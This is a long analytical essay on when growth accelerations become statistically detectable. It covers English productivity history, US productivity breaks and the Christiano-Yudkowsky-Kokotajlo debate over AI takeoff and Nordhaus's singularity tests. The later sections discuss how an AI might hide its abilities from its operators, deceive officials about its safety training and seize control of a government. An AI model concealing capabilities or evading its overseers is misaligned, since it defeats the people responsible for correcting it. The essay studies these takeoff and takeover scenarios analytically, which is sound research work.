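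In his 1798 essay on population, Thomas Malthus's most generous assumption was that Britain might add, every 25 years, as much food as it was then producing. Because the increase would stay the same size, growth would slow from nearly 3% a year in the first 25 years to about 0.7% a century later. David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected a growing population to push farming onto worse and worse land until rents had absorbed profits and nobody had a reason to invest. He thought better machinery and imported grain could delay this but not prevent it.

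Smith, Malthus and Ricardo described the previous five hundred years well and lived among canals, cotton mills and steam engines, but none of them forecast the sustained rise in income per head that followed. Britain held its first census only in 1801, so they had no data series in which to look for a break in growth, and the wages they could observe gave them little reason to expect one.

### When English productivity began to grow

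Modern economists can look further back with better tools, but plague makes early changes in growth hard to detect, as Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) explain in *When Did Growth Begin?*. The Black Death and later epidemics halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose a great deal as a result. An observer in 1450 might have taken this for progress. But wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

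To separate productivity from plague, the paper starts from a relation between wages and population. In its simplest form, with everything in logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − α × population

Here α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land. The Black Death provides an estimate of α because it cut the population sharply for reasons unrelated to wages. Once α is known, changes in productivity can be calculated from wages and population. If population and wages both return to their old values, as they had by 1630, productivity hasn't changed. If α is one half and population rises by 10% while wages stay level, productivity must have risen by about 5%.

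By this method, English productivity didn't grow between 1250 and 1590. It then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and by about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The first change in the growth rate came almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the paper discusses possible earlier causes, such as printing, the Reformation and expanding trade.

Growth of 2% a decade is 0.2% a year, too slow for anyone living through it to notice. It did not show up in eighteenth-century wages either, because the population grew fast enough to keep wages flat even as productivity rose. Wages could also stay high for generations without any lasting progress, then fall again, because the population recovered slowly from plague. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before industrialisation, it took more than a century to make up even half of such a loss. Anyone relying on wages would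 have wrongly concluded that growth had changed in the fifteenth century and missed the actual change in the eighteenth.

The date of the second break is hard to determine, even with two centuries of hindsight. The paper's estimates changed over several drafts.

| Version | First phase of growth | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4% a decade, 1600–1810 | Rapid acceleration after that |
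| March 2023 | 3% a decade, 1600–1760 | 6% a decade, 1770–1860 |
| Published, 2025 | 2% a decade, 1600–1800 | 5% a decade, 1810–1860 |

The 2021 figures come from the abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), and the 2023 figures come from the draft that Bouscasse and colleagues circulated in March of that year. The estimate of growth in the first phase halved between the first version and the last. The estimated date of the second break moved from about 1810 to the 1760s and then back, while the first break stayed at 1600 in every version.

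The size of the second break depends on how the model treats land. Steam power let factories get energy from coal instead of from crops, horses and wood, so land mattered less. The published version of the model allows for this, and in it the declining importance of land explains much of the extra growth in output. Keeping the importance of land fixed makes the 1810 jump in productivity much larger. In Gregory Clark's older series, which is based on wages, rents and other payments, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

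Tests on output give other dates. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills looked for changes of trend in British output from 1270 to 1913, and found that output per person had no upward trend until the 1660s. Its growth then accelerated twice, once before the industrial revolution and once after. The trend in total output changed in 1781. Depending on the series, growth changed around 1600, the 1660s, 1781 or 1810. A warning based on the first date would have come about two hundred years before one based on the last.

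There may also have been no break for the world as a whole. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, plots the doubling time of world output against the level of output. Both scales are logarithmic, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line, and the industrial revolution falls almost perfectly on it. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and says it has no considered view on the question. If the analysis is right, an observer would have had to detect a slow, continuing acceleration, which is harder than detecting a sudden jump in the growth rate.

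### How many years of data a change needs

Suppose growth has averaged 2% a year and then rises to an average of 3%. Each year's figure also contains noise, from causes such as harvests, recessions and strikes, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of years fall within 2 points of the average. A single year at 3% therefore can't establish that the average has risen, but averaging over more years reduces the noise. If the noise is independent from one year to the next, the typical error in an average over n years is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly noise.

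A common rule treats a change as real when it is at least twice the typical error. Writing Δ for the size of the change, this means that Δ must be at least 2σ/√n. Solving for n gives

years needed = (2σ/Δ)²

With σ = 2 and Δ = 1, the wait is 16 years. Because Δ is squared, halving the change makes the wait four times as long.

| Change in growth | Years needed with noise of 1 point | Years needed with noise of 2 points |
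|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 16 | 64 |
| 2% to 3% | 4 | 16 |
| 2% to 4% | 1 | 4 |
| 2% to 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 2% to 10% | 1 | 1 |

The table rounds up to whole years. A jump to 10% would be obvious at once, since a year at 10% lies four standard deviations above the old average. A change big enough to matter would therefore not take decades of statistics to detect. But if growth goes straight from 2% to 10%, the transition is already under way when an observer spots it in the first year, so the growth figures give no advance warning.

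For smaller changes, 16 years is optimistic. By then the observer has only an even chance of detecting the change, because the measured average is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it. It takes about 32 years to have an 80% chance of detection.

The formula also assumes that we know the old average exactly. If we have only 30 years of data from the old era, the uncertainty in that average lengthens the wait from 16 years to 34. If the old era lasted 16 years or less, this test cannot establish a one-point change, however much later data we have. Long, stable eras therefore make better baselines. This is a problem for Europe after 1945, because reconstruction and catch-up made the early decades unusual.

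### Why the wait is usually longer

The calculation so far assumes that the observer knows when growth may have changed. Normally the observer doesn't know, and so tests the year with the sharpest contrast between growth before and after it. But some year in any noisy series will look like a turning point, so the test has to be stricter. Standard tests for a break at an unknown date require a contrast of about three times the typical error instead of two, which increases the time needed to detect a change from 16 years to 36.

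Choosing among countries creates the same problem. If twenty independent economies each have about a 2% chance of showing a spurious rise, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in three. An observer who then writes about that country alone will make the spurious rise seem very convincing.

Noise also tends to persist from year to year. Recessions last more than one year, and a housing boom can keep growth above its trend for five. If a fraction ρ of each year's deviation carries over into the next, the wait grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.3 the 16 years become 30, and with ρ = 0.5 they become 48. If the date of the change is also unknown and ρ is 0.3, a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 67 years to establish, and few eras of growth last that long.

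Detecting a change in growth takes less time when the noise reverses itself. A bad harvest, for example, lowers growth in one year and raises it in the next, leaving output at the level it would have reached anyway. If the only noise is an error of about 5% in each estimate of output, the error in average growth between two dates is inversely proportional to the number of years between them. Detecting a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the annual growth rate would then take about 47 years. A statistician in 1700 with decent estimates of output would have been in roughly this position. With errors of 20%, detection would take nearly two centuries.

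More years of data can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year because they undercount software, the thirty-year average will also be half a point too low. They may correct the undercount later, and a break in the growth rate can then appear or vanish in years whose figures seemed settled.

*Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) shows how unstable the estimated date of a change in growth can be, even with good modern data. It looks for a single break in the growth of American output, using 284 quarterly figures from 1947 to 2018. One model puts the break in the first quarter of 1973, when productivity is generally thought to have slowed. In another version of the model, the date depends on the length of the sample, and with a shorter sample, two estimation methods give 1966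 and 1958. The date can therefore be uncertain by fifteen years, even half a century after the event.

A transition may also build up gradually. If growth rises by r points each year from a known starting average, the average excess after n years is about rn/2, and the same rule of thumb gives

years needed = (4σ/r)^(2/3)

With σ = 2 and growth rising by 0.1 percentage points a year, the rise becomes detectable after about 19 years, when growth is almost 2 points higher than at the start. If growth rises by 1 point a year, the rise is detectable after 4 years, when growth is 4 points higher. Growth that started at 3% would then be 7%, and it would take another 23 years to reach 30% at the same pace, or less time if the rise accelerated.

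Large jumps need a different check, because single years can be very misleading for reasons that the formula leaves out. Britain's economy grew by more than 8% in 2021, its fastest rate since the Second World War, after shrinking by about 10% in 2020 during the lockdowns. Ireland reported growth of about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there. Comparing output with its earlier peak rules out the British jump but not the Irish one, which would have caused a false alarm for anyone using a threshold of 10%. Irish employment, wages and electricity use showed no similar jump, so it is sensible to look for a jump in several series before believing it.

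### Three changes in American productivity

The United States has carefully measured output per hour of work since 1947, and the growth rate of output per hour has changed three times. The rates here are approximate because they depend on the exact years chosen and on later revisions.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | When economists broadly recognised the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | Nearly 3% | – |
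| 1973–1995 | About 1.5% | Late 1970s |
| 1995–2004 | About 3% | Around 2000 |
| 2004–2019 | About 1.5% | Early to mid-2010s |

Each change was about 1.4 points. With yearly noise of around 1.5 points, the simple formula gives a wait of 4 to 5 years, and the stricter test, which assumes the date of the change is unknown, gives about 10. In practice, economists took about 5 to 10 years to detect the changes, so these calculations are a decent guide to how long detection takes.

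Economists recognised the productivity slowdown of 1973 well before they could explain it. William Nordhaus published "The Recent Productivity Slowdown" in 1972, a year before the date economists now usually give, but he was writing about weak growth in the late 1960s. The oil shock and deep recession that followed offered an obvious temporary explanation, and in 1976 productivity rebounded. It weakened again towards the end of the decade, and by 1979 Edward Denison had written a book trying to account for the slowdown. He went through a long list of possible causes but could not explain much of the slowdown.

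By the time productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, many people had given up waiting for it. Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, began to suspect that the statistics were wrong. Profits were high and prices were rising slowly even though pay was going up, which is hard to explain if productivity is stagnant. He was largely right, and he recognized the problem about three years before most economists by checking whether different data series were consistent with each other.

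The official figures reflected the revival in stages. In 1999 statisticians began to count business software as investment, which raised measured growth for both past and current years. Robert Gordon remained sceptical. He argued that the gains were concentrated in the making of computers and other durable goods and that a booming economy accounted for part of the rest, which was reasonable given the data he had. But the revival continued through the recession of 2001, which made the boom a less convincing explanation.

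But by the time economists had accepted the revival, it was about half over. In the mid-2000s many forecasters expected productivity to keep growing at around 2.5% a year, just as its growth was slowing again. The financial crisis then made the slowdown hard to see. Firms cut workers faster than output in 2009, so output per hour jumped, and the weak years that followed looked like the aftermath of a crash. In 2014 John Fernald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that the slowdown had started before the recession, around 2004, and was most marked in industries that produce or heavily use information technology. If he is right, it took about ten years to date the slowdown correctly.

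### The argument over 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since 2023, and economists disagree about whether this is a fourth break. The strongest figures are for the second and third quarters of 2025, when output per hour grew at annual rates of 4.1% and 4.9%, according to estimates the Bureau of Labor Statistics published early in 2026. The Bureau had first put the second-quarter figure at 2.4%, then at 3.3%. Its estimate for that quarter thus rose by 1.7 points in about five months, more than average growth changed at any of the three earlier breaks.

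Quarterly rates like these exaggerate both rises and falls, because they show what would happen if one quarter's change continued for a year. Productivity had also fallen in the first quarter of 2025, when companies rushed to import goods ahead of new tariffs, which reduced measured output. Productivity growth averaged only a little above 2% over the three quarters.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued early in 2026 that the benefits of AI were beginning to show. He has long held that a major new technology first lowers measured productivity, because firms spend time and money on reorganising that the accounts don't count as investment, and then raises it once the reorganisation makes them more productive. On this view, we should expect a weak decade followed by a rise, but the weak decade would have looked the same if no rise had been coming.

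The pick-up has other possible explanations. Workers changed jobs in unusual numbers after the pandemic and may have ended up in more productive ones. Companies nervous about the future often push their existing staff to produce more, which can't go on indefinitely. Spending on data centres also raises output directly, whether or not the AI they run makes anyone else more productive. One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether the gains are largest in the industries that use AI most, and whether they last through a recession, as the gains of the 1990s did.

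The figures for total productivity can't yet show whether growth has risen. If the old average is 1.5% and the yearly noise is 1.5 percentage points, growth over the four full years from 2023 to 2026 would have to average 3% to pass the simple test, and about 3.75% to pass the stricter one for a break at an unknown date. If the true rate has risen only to 2.5%, the simple test needs nine years of data, through the end of 2031. Even at 2.5%, American productivity would be growing more slowly than it did between 1995 and 2004.

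## Whether output would speed up gradually, and before the decisive events

Paul Christiano predicted in 2018 that economic growth would speed up before AI has its most dramatic effects, with world output completing a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Statisticians would notice a four-year doubling without any special test, whereas they may need until 2031 to confirm that American productivity growth has risen by one percentage point.

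To double in four years, output must grow by an average of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, and to double in one year it must grow by 100%. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before any two-year doubling (41% a year).

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if it meets his condition. It would be slow only compared with the alternatives, since growth might still rise from 19% to 100% within a few years.

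### Why there might be early stages

Christiano's main reason for expecting a gradual speedup is that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. If AI that doubles output in a year is possible, AI that raises growth to 50% should come earlier, and he guessed years earlier. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

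Investors have a reason to fund less powerful systems first. Suppose a company could raise the money to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that amount would probably have paid for a weaker system that could still transform the economy, and its owners would have made six months of enormous profits.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He debated his prediction online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about AI for over two decades (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano said that if some system could go from modest to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and the transformation would have started with that one. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they were. At that point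 its usefulness might double in about a year, which is very fast but not instantaneous.

If he is right, people will live through several years of unprecedented growth before the most powerful systems exist. That growth would be a true warning if it left people enough time to act on it.

### What a hyperbola implies

On the hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. So the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes 2^B years. Christiano's prediction comes true if this is at most four years:

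2^B ≤ 4, which means B ≤ 2

This holds whenever each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before. Kremer's model has B = 1 and Roodman's preferred estimate is B = 0.55, so both easily meet this condition.

The same formula shows how much notice the four-year doubling would give. A doubling that lasts D years begins D/(1 − 2^(−B)) years before the singular date. Using this for both doublings, the time from the end of the first four-year doubling to the start of the first one-year doubling is

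3/(1 − 2^(−B)) − 4 years

| B | Length of the doubling just before the one-year doubling | Years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 years | 15 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 years | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 4 years | 0 |
| 3 | 8 years | Prediction fails |

The prediction can therefore come true and still leave no time between the two doublings. But observers wouldn't have to wait for the four-year doubling to finish, because with B = 1, growth is already 12.5% a year when that doubling begins, six years before the one-year doubling starts.

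All this assumes that output follows a smooth curve, which is exactly what Christiano's critics dispute.

### The historical check

The historical version of the prediction is that whenever world output doubled in some number of years, it had already doubled once in at most four times as many. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares this rule with estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which come from DeLong. The rule held with two apparent exceptions:

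- Between 4000 and 3000 BCE output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BCE it doubled in 6,000 years, and it had probably not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. In the estimates leading up to 10,000 BCE, output took 15,000 years to grow by a third of the amount needed for a doubling.

The rule also nearly failed once. Output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, but it hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years just before. The rule still held because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery.

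The industrial revolution easily meets the rule that each doubling of output must take at least 25% as long as the one before. In Roodman's figures, the doublings that ended around 1660, 1820, 1883, 1917, 1952 and 1967 took roughly 315, 157, 63, 34, 35 and 15 years. Each took at least about 40% as long as the one before.

So the pattern held for industry but apparently not for farming. Christiano had chosen the factor of four partly because he thought history contained no exceptions to it. He accepted the correction, though he suspected better data would make the early accelerations look less sharp.

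He may well be right, because the exceptions depend on very few numbers. The usual population estimates are about 7 million for 4000 BCE and 14 million for 3000 BCE, and interpolation gives about 4.4 million for 8000 BCE. If the population in 4000 BCE was really 9 million, it had already doubled over the previous four thousand years and then grew by only 56% in the next thousand, so the later exception disappears. An error of 2 million is well within the uncertainty for that date.

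Sparse data can hide exceptions too. With one estimate every thousand years, a population that didn't grow for nine centuries and doubled in the tenth looks as if it grew steadily. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind its check was temporarily wrong, and had not removed the note when it last revised the page that September. The check is decent evidence about the last few centuries, but it can't show whether farming began gradually or abruptly.

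### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Output would not double in four years beforehand, and nobody would ever record growth of 3,000%. If he is right, growth figures will give no warning.

He accepted that every powerful system will have forerunners, but denied that their effects must be nearly as large. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If each generation of splitting is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over ten thousand generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows by about the same factor. An hour before the first pile could sustain a reaction, there was one that almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. Similarly, chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have no technology that comes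 close to reaching the Moon.

Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep AI's early benefits out of the output figures. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour hardly helps when approvals take months or years. Similarly, AI can't increase home building where local rules forbid it. On his view, output would depart from its trend only when an AI could ignore the rules.

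An AI might also have reasons to conceal its abilities. If it could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators, it would wait to act until it was certain of hiding all of them. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly.

Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for being useful or inventing things, so there was no reason for progress on those measures to be smooth. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. He also thought it unlikely that every country would block improvements in factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. And if technology could go from ordinary to world-ending without warning, some products should go from nothing to $100 billion a year without warning.

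Yudkowsky answered that the decisive system might be an odd prototype outside the main line of investment, as the Wright brothers' aircraft was. Christiano thought this unlikely once companies were spending hundreds of billions on the technology. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a test when Christiano suggested checking whether world output grows 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, as long as AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. Christiano thought it very likely but worried that it might come too late to be helpful.

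Growth of 10% would be evidence for Christiano, but continued growth of 3% would not favor either man, because both expect it for now. They found nothing that would prove Yudkowsky right much before the end. Ordinary growth is therefore reassuring only if one already assumes that Christiano is right.

### When AI is a separate sector

Output could also jump unexpectedly without any catastrophe, even if AI had improved steadily for decades. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part driven by AI and the rest. The AI part grows quickly but hardly affects total output until it is nearly as large as the rest, and by then AI is about to transform the world.

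Christiano's reply starts with a simple case. Suppose AI can do anything people can do, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is only 1/81 of human output, so the total is barely above 1. Growth in AI output alone nearly doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the prediction that output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year just about holds.

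At other speeds, let AI output grow by a factor g each year, and write a for AI output as a share of human output. If human output is constant at 1, the one-year doubling begins when

1 + g·a = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(g − 2)

When AI grows faster, *a* is smaller, so the one-year doubling arrives while AI is still a modest part of the economy. The table shows the same calculation with human output growing by 3% a year.

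| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold |

The prediction fails if AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. At tenfold growth, total output would rise by 4% in one year, 14% in the next and 100% in the third. At 2.5-fold growth, total output would grow at an obviously abnormal rate for many years in a row. If AI output no more than doubles each year, total output would never double within a year.

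When Christiano wrote his reply, he thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year, which on this arithmetic would make his own prediction wrong. But he expected several things to slow that growth. AI and people make each other more productive, so AI adds to output well before it can replace anyone. AI research also needs computers and large training runs, which companies can't expand as fast as they can copy software. Investment has also been rising steeply, which gets harder to sustain as the sums get bigger.

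There were also arguments that output might not speed up gradually, or before the decisive events. AI systems might work mainly on AI research, where few people work, so progress could speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Another contributor to the discussion argued that people and AI would help each other very little, because the slowest step limits any joint process. If that step is human, most of the gain comes only when AI does the whole job.

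Christiano had once given his prediction a 30% chance of failing. In this reply he raised that to 40–50%, though nearly all of the increase came from scenarios that only narrowly miss the condition. He gave less than a 10% chance to something really sudden.

He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a gradual acceleration very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the answer dependent on how investors value AI companies. (Press reports in August 2026 put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, at a little over $100 billion a year.)

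### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on how abruptly output accelerates. He cares about the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but through different capabilities and after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to arrive together. He thought the point of no return would probably come first, though he accepted that it could come years after growth sped up.

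One reason is that AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a single very capable system might be enough to gain control of a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

Power can also change hands faster than an economy can rebuild itself. Companies have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with rivals that paid for their plants long ago. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. An AI with bad goals might be able to take power without a conquest, by persuading the people in charge that its safety training had worked. Many respected experts would probably be telling them the same thing.

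Other routes don't involve an AI with goals of its own. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the public argument about them. AI-generated persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do. Rival powers might keep their best systems secret, so almost nothing reached the market. Somebody might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which Kokotajlo thought could be easier than accelerating world growth. Or research might speed up so much that laboratories built something far more dangerous before the robots invented a few years earlier began to raise output.

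Kokotajlo reasoned that with so many routes, at least one is fairly likely. That is true if each has a reasonable chance, but he didn't estimate the chances, and someone else could write an equally long list of ways for growth to come first. Christiano wasn't persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expected AI products to reach users much faster than earlier technologies had, so they could raise growth in the months or years before much better systems arrived.

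Even if Christiano's prediction comes true, the warning could come too late. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government requisitions the main computing centres and builds an AI that is as capable as a person but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise the people who might restrain it. By the time costs fall and growth rises, the point of no return has passed. Various restrictions slow things down, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted.

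### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's precedent is European expansion. By 1700, he wrote, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth didn't clearly pick up until about 1850. Anyone who relied on world growth to warn of European dominance would have been at least 150 years late.

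This overstates how much Europeans controlled. In 1700 native peoples still held much of the interior of North America, Amazonia and Patagonia, and the Dutch ruled only parts of the East Indies. But the Spanish ruled the great population centres of Mexico and Peru, and probably no one could have reversed that by then.

A better objection is that world output was the wrong series to watch. A transition starts in particular places, so growth should rise in the leading economies first, and the commenter in the earlier debate had shown that British growth was already unusual by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure, and said that the precedent now gave his argument less support than he had thought.

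Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru by the middle of the sixteenth century, decades before English productivity began to grow around 1600. Spanish population growth barely rose in the two centuries after 1500. The Aztec and Inca rulers would therefore have had no warning even from perfect growth figures for every country in Europe. Such figures might have helped rulers in India, where Britain took control of Bengal only after 1757.

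The precedent is an imperfect guide to AI, because conquest in the Americas depended heavily on epidemics. But it shows that power can shift decisively to a country before that country's growth speeds up.

Watching the leading economies does give somewhat earlier warning. Davidson uses "frontier" for the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per head. Suppose a new sector exists only in a frontier country with a quarter of world output. Its share of that country's economy is four times its share of the world's. If the sector grows at 30% a year and everything else at 3%, it reaches any given share of the national economy about six years before it reaches the same share of the world economy. If the sector triples every year, the lead is only about 16 months.

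### What official output can miss

An acceleration can also begin without showing up in official figures. Statisticians measure growth by adding up spending and removing the effect of price changes, so the result depends on how they combine prices that move differently.

Suppose AI makes half of what people buy much cheaper, while total spending and the price of the other half (housing and childcare, say) stay the same. If the cheaper half falls tenfold in price, a basket that used to cost 100 costs 5 + 50 = 55, so the same money buys 1.8 baskets. If it falls ten-thousandfold, the basket costs just over 50, and the same money buys 2.0 baskets. Measured output rises by almost the same amount in both cases, although the second involves a far bigger change in technology.

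Many countries now update the weights in their price indices every year, which can give very different answers. If people keep spending half their money on the cheap goods, measured output rises 3.2-fold in the tenfold case and 100-fold in the ten-thousandfold case. If they soon have all the cheap goods they want and spend the savings on housing, the increases fall back towards 1.8-fold and 2.0-fold. Whether output has "doubled in a year" may therefore depend on what people do with the money they save. Christiano accepted that some reasonable measures of output would show a sudden takeoff and others a gradual one, depending mostly on how they value AI research.

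Price indices also account poorly for new and better products. William Nordhaus calculated in the 1990s that conventional indices had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand over two centuries. They tracked the prices of candles, lamps and fuel instead of the price of the light these gave. Similarly, if an AI subscription improves greatly but its price stays the same, the improvement adds nothing to measured growth unless statisticians adjust for quality. A free service adds very little whether or not they adjust.

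Research inside companies is even harder to see. National accounts generally value the research a company does for itself at what it costs, so if AI lets a laboratory do ten times as much research on the same budget, its measured investment doesn't change. Christiano and Kokotajlo both expect this research to drive the acceleration, and it could grow enormously inside a few firms before it affected output.

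The uncounted reorganisation that Brynjolfsson describes can hide growth as well. Suppose true growth rises from 3% to 4% a year, but each year firms move an extra 1% of working time from making things to retraining staff and redesigning work around AI. Measured growth stays at about 3%. Firms couldn't keep this up for long, because after ten years a tenth of all work would be going into reorganisation. Reorganisation could hide a rise in growth of a percentage point or two for several years, but not output doubling in four years.

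American factories went through a long adjustment of this kind with electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, and many owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out their buildings to suit the work. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

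## Economic and financial tests of an approaching acceleration

Someone who understood what electric motors could do might have tracked how factories used them instead of waiting for productivity to surge. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, took this approach to computers. He defines a "singularity" as growth above 20% a year, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. He built a growth model, worked out which parts of the economy should change as an acceleration approached, and looked for those changes in American data. The first draft dates from 2015, and the published article is Nordhaus (2021).

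### Substitutes and complements

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Economic growth didn't speed up to match, because computation can't replace goods such as food, and producing almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the effect of cheap computing on growth depends on how easily it can replace these other inputs.

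Suppose a house costs 100, of which 5 pays for the design and 95 for builders and materials. If computers make the design free, the house costs 95, and further progress in computing can't reduce that, because computing and building are complements. But if computer-controlled machines can lay bricks, machines and builders are substitutes, and cheaper computing can keep reducing a much larger part of the cost.

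Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of computing relative to labour when the relative price of computing falls by 1%. In the table, computing starts at 10% of costs and becomes a thousand times cheaper.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in computing used per worker | Computing's share of costs afterwards |
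|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| 1.25 | 5,600-fold | 38% |
| 2 | 1,000,000-fold | 99% |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is below 1, computing gets so cheap that its share of firms' costs falls almost to zero. If the elasticity is above 1, firms' use of computing grows faster than its price falls, so its share rises until it makes up most of their costs.

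### The model

Nordhaus treats all capital as information capital and puts every other input under labour. Effective capital is the quantity of machines multiplied by their quality, and

growth of output = α × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour)

In competitive markets, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. With an elasticity below 1, α falls towards zero and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. With an elasticity of exactly 1, α stays constant and growth is steady. Above 1, α rises towards 1, and labour no longer holds growth back. Output is then proportional to effective capital, and

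growth of output = h + s × (output / capital)

where h is the yearly improvement in quality and s is the share of output that people reinvest. Suppose h is 10%, s is 20% and output is half the capital stock, which gives growth of 20%. Better machines double the ratio of output to capital in about seven years, so growth rises to 30%, and after seven more years to 50%. Growth has no upper limit, but unlike a hyperbola this curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

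In his simulation, machines improve by 10% a year, the workforce is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also soar, even though workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%, so he uses 80% as the warning level.

How long this takes depends heavily on the elasticity. For capital's share to rise from a third to 80%, its income relative to labour's must rise eightfold. With an elasticity of 1.25, that ratio rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker, which must therefore grow about 33,000-fold. This would take about 70 years if effective capital per worker grew by 15% a year. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio rises with the square root, so a 64-fold increase is enough, which would take about 28 years at the same growth rate.

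### What the tests showed

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper fastest, which would move total growth towards that of the fastest-improving industries. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from those categories, reducing growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on information services did rise as their prices fell, but without a consistent statistical pattern. Even if consumers had responded strongly, growth could only have approached the rate of the fastest industries, while substitution in production can make growth accelerate without limit.

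His six tests of production gave mixed results:

| What the model predicts | What American data showed | Verdict and time left |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| A rising capital share of income | Up 0.2 points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years |
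| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960, then roughly level | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, especially intellectual property | Positive, over 100 years |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raising productivity in other industries | No broad rise through 2014 | Negative |

The first test is the most important but also the least informative. Nordhaus found that information capital replaces other inputs fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, though the elasticity for equipment may have fallen below 1 since 2000. He also sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant. For example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. We therefore can't predict the effect of replacing pilots from decades of data on technology that helps them.

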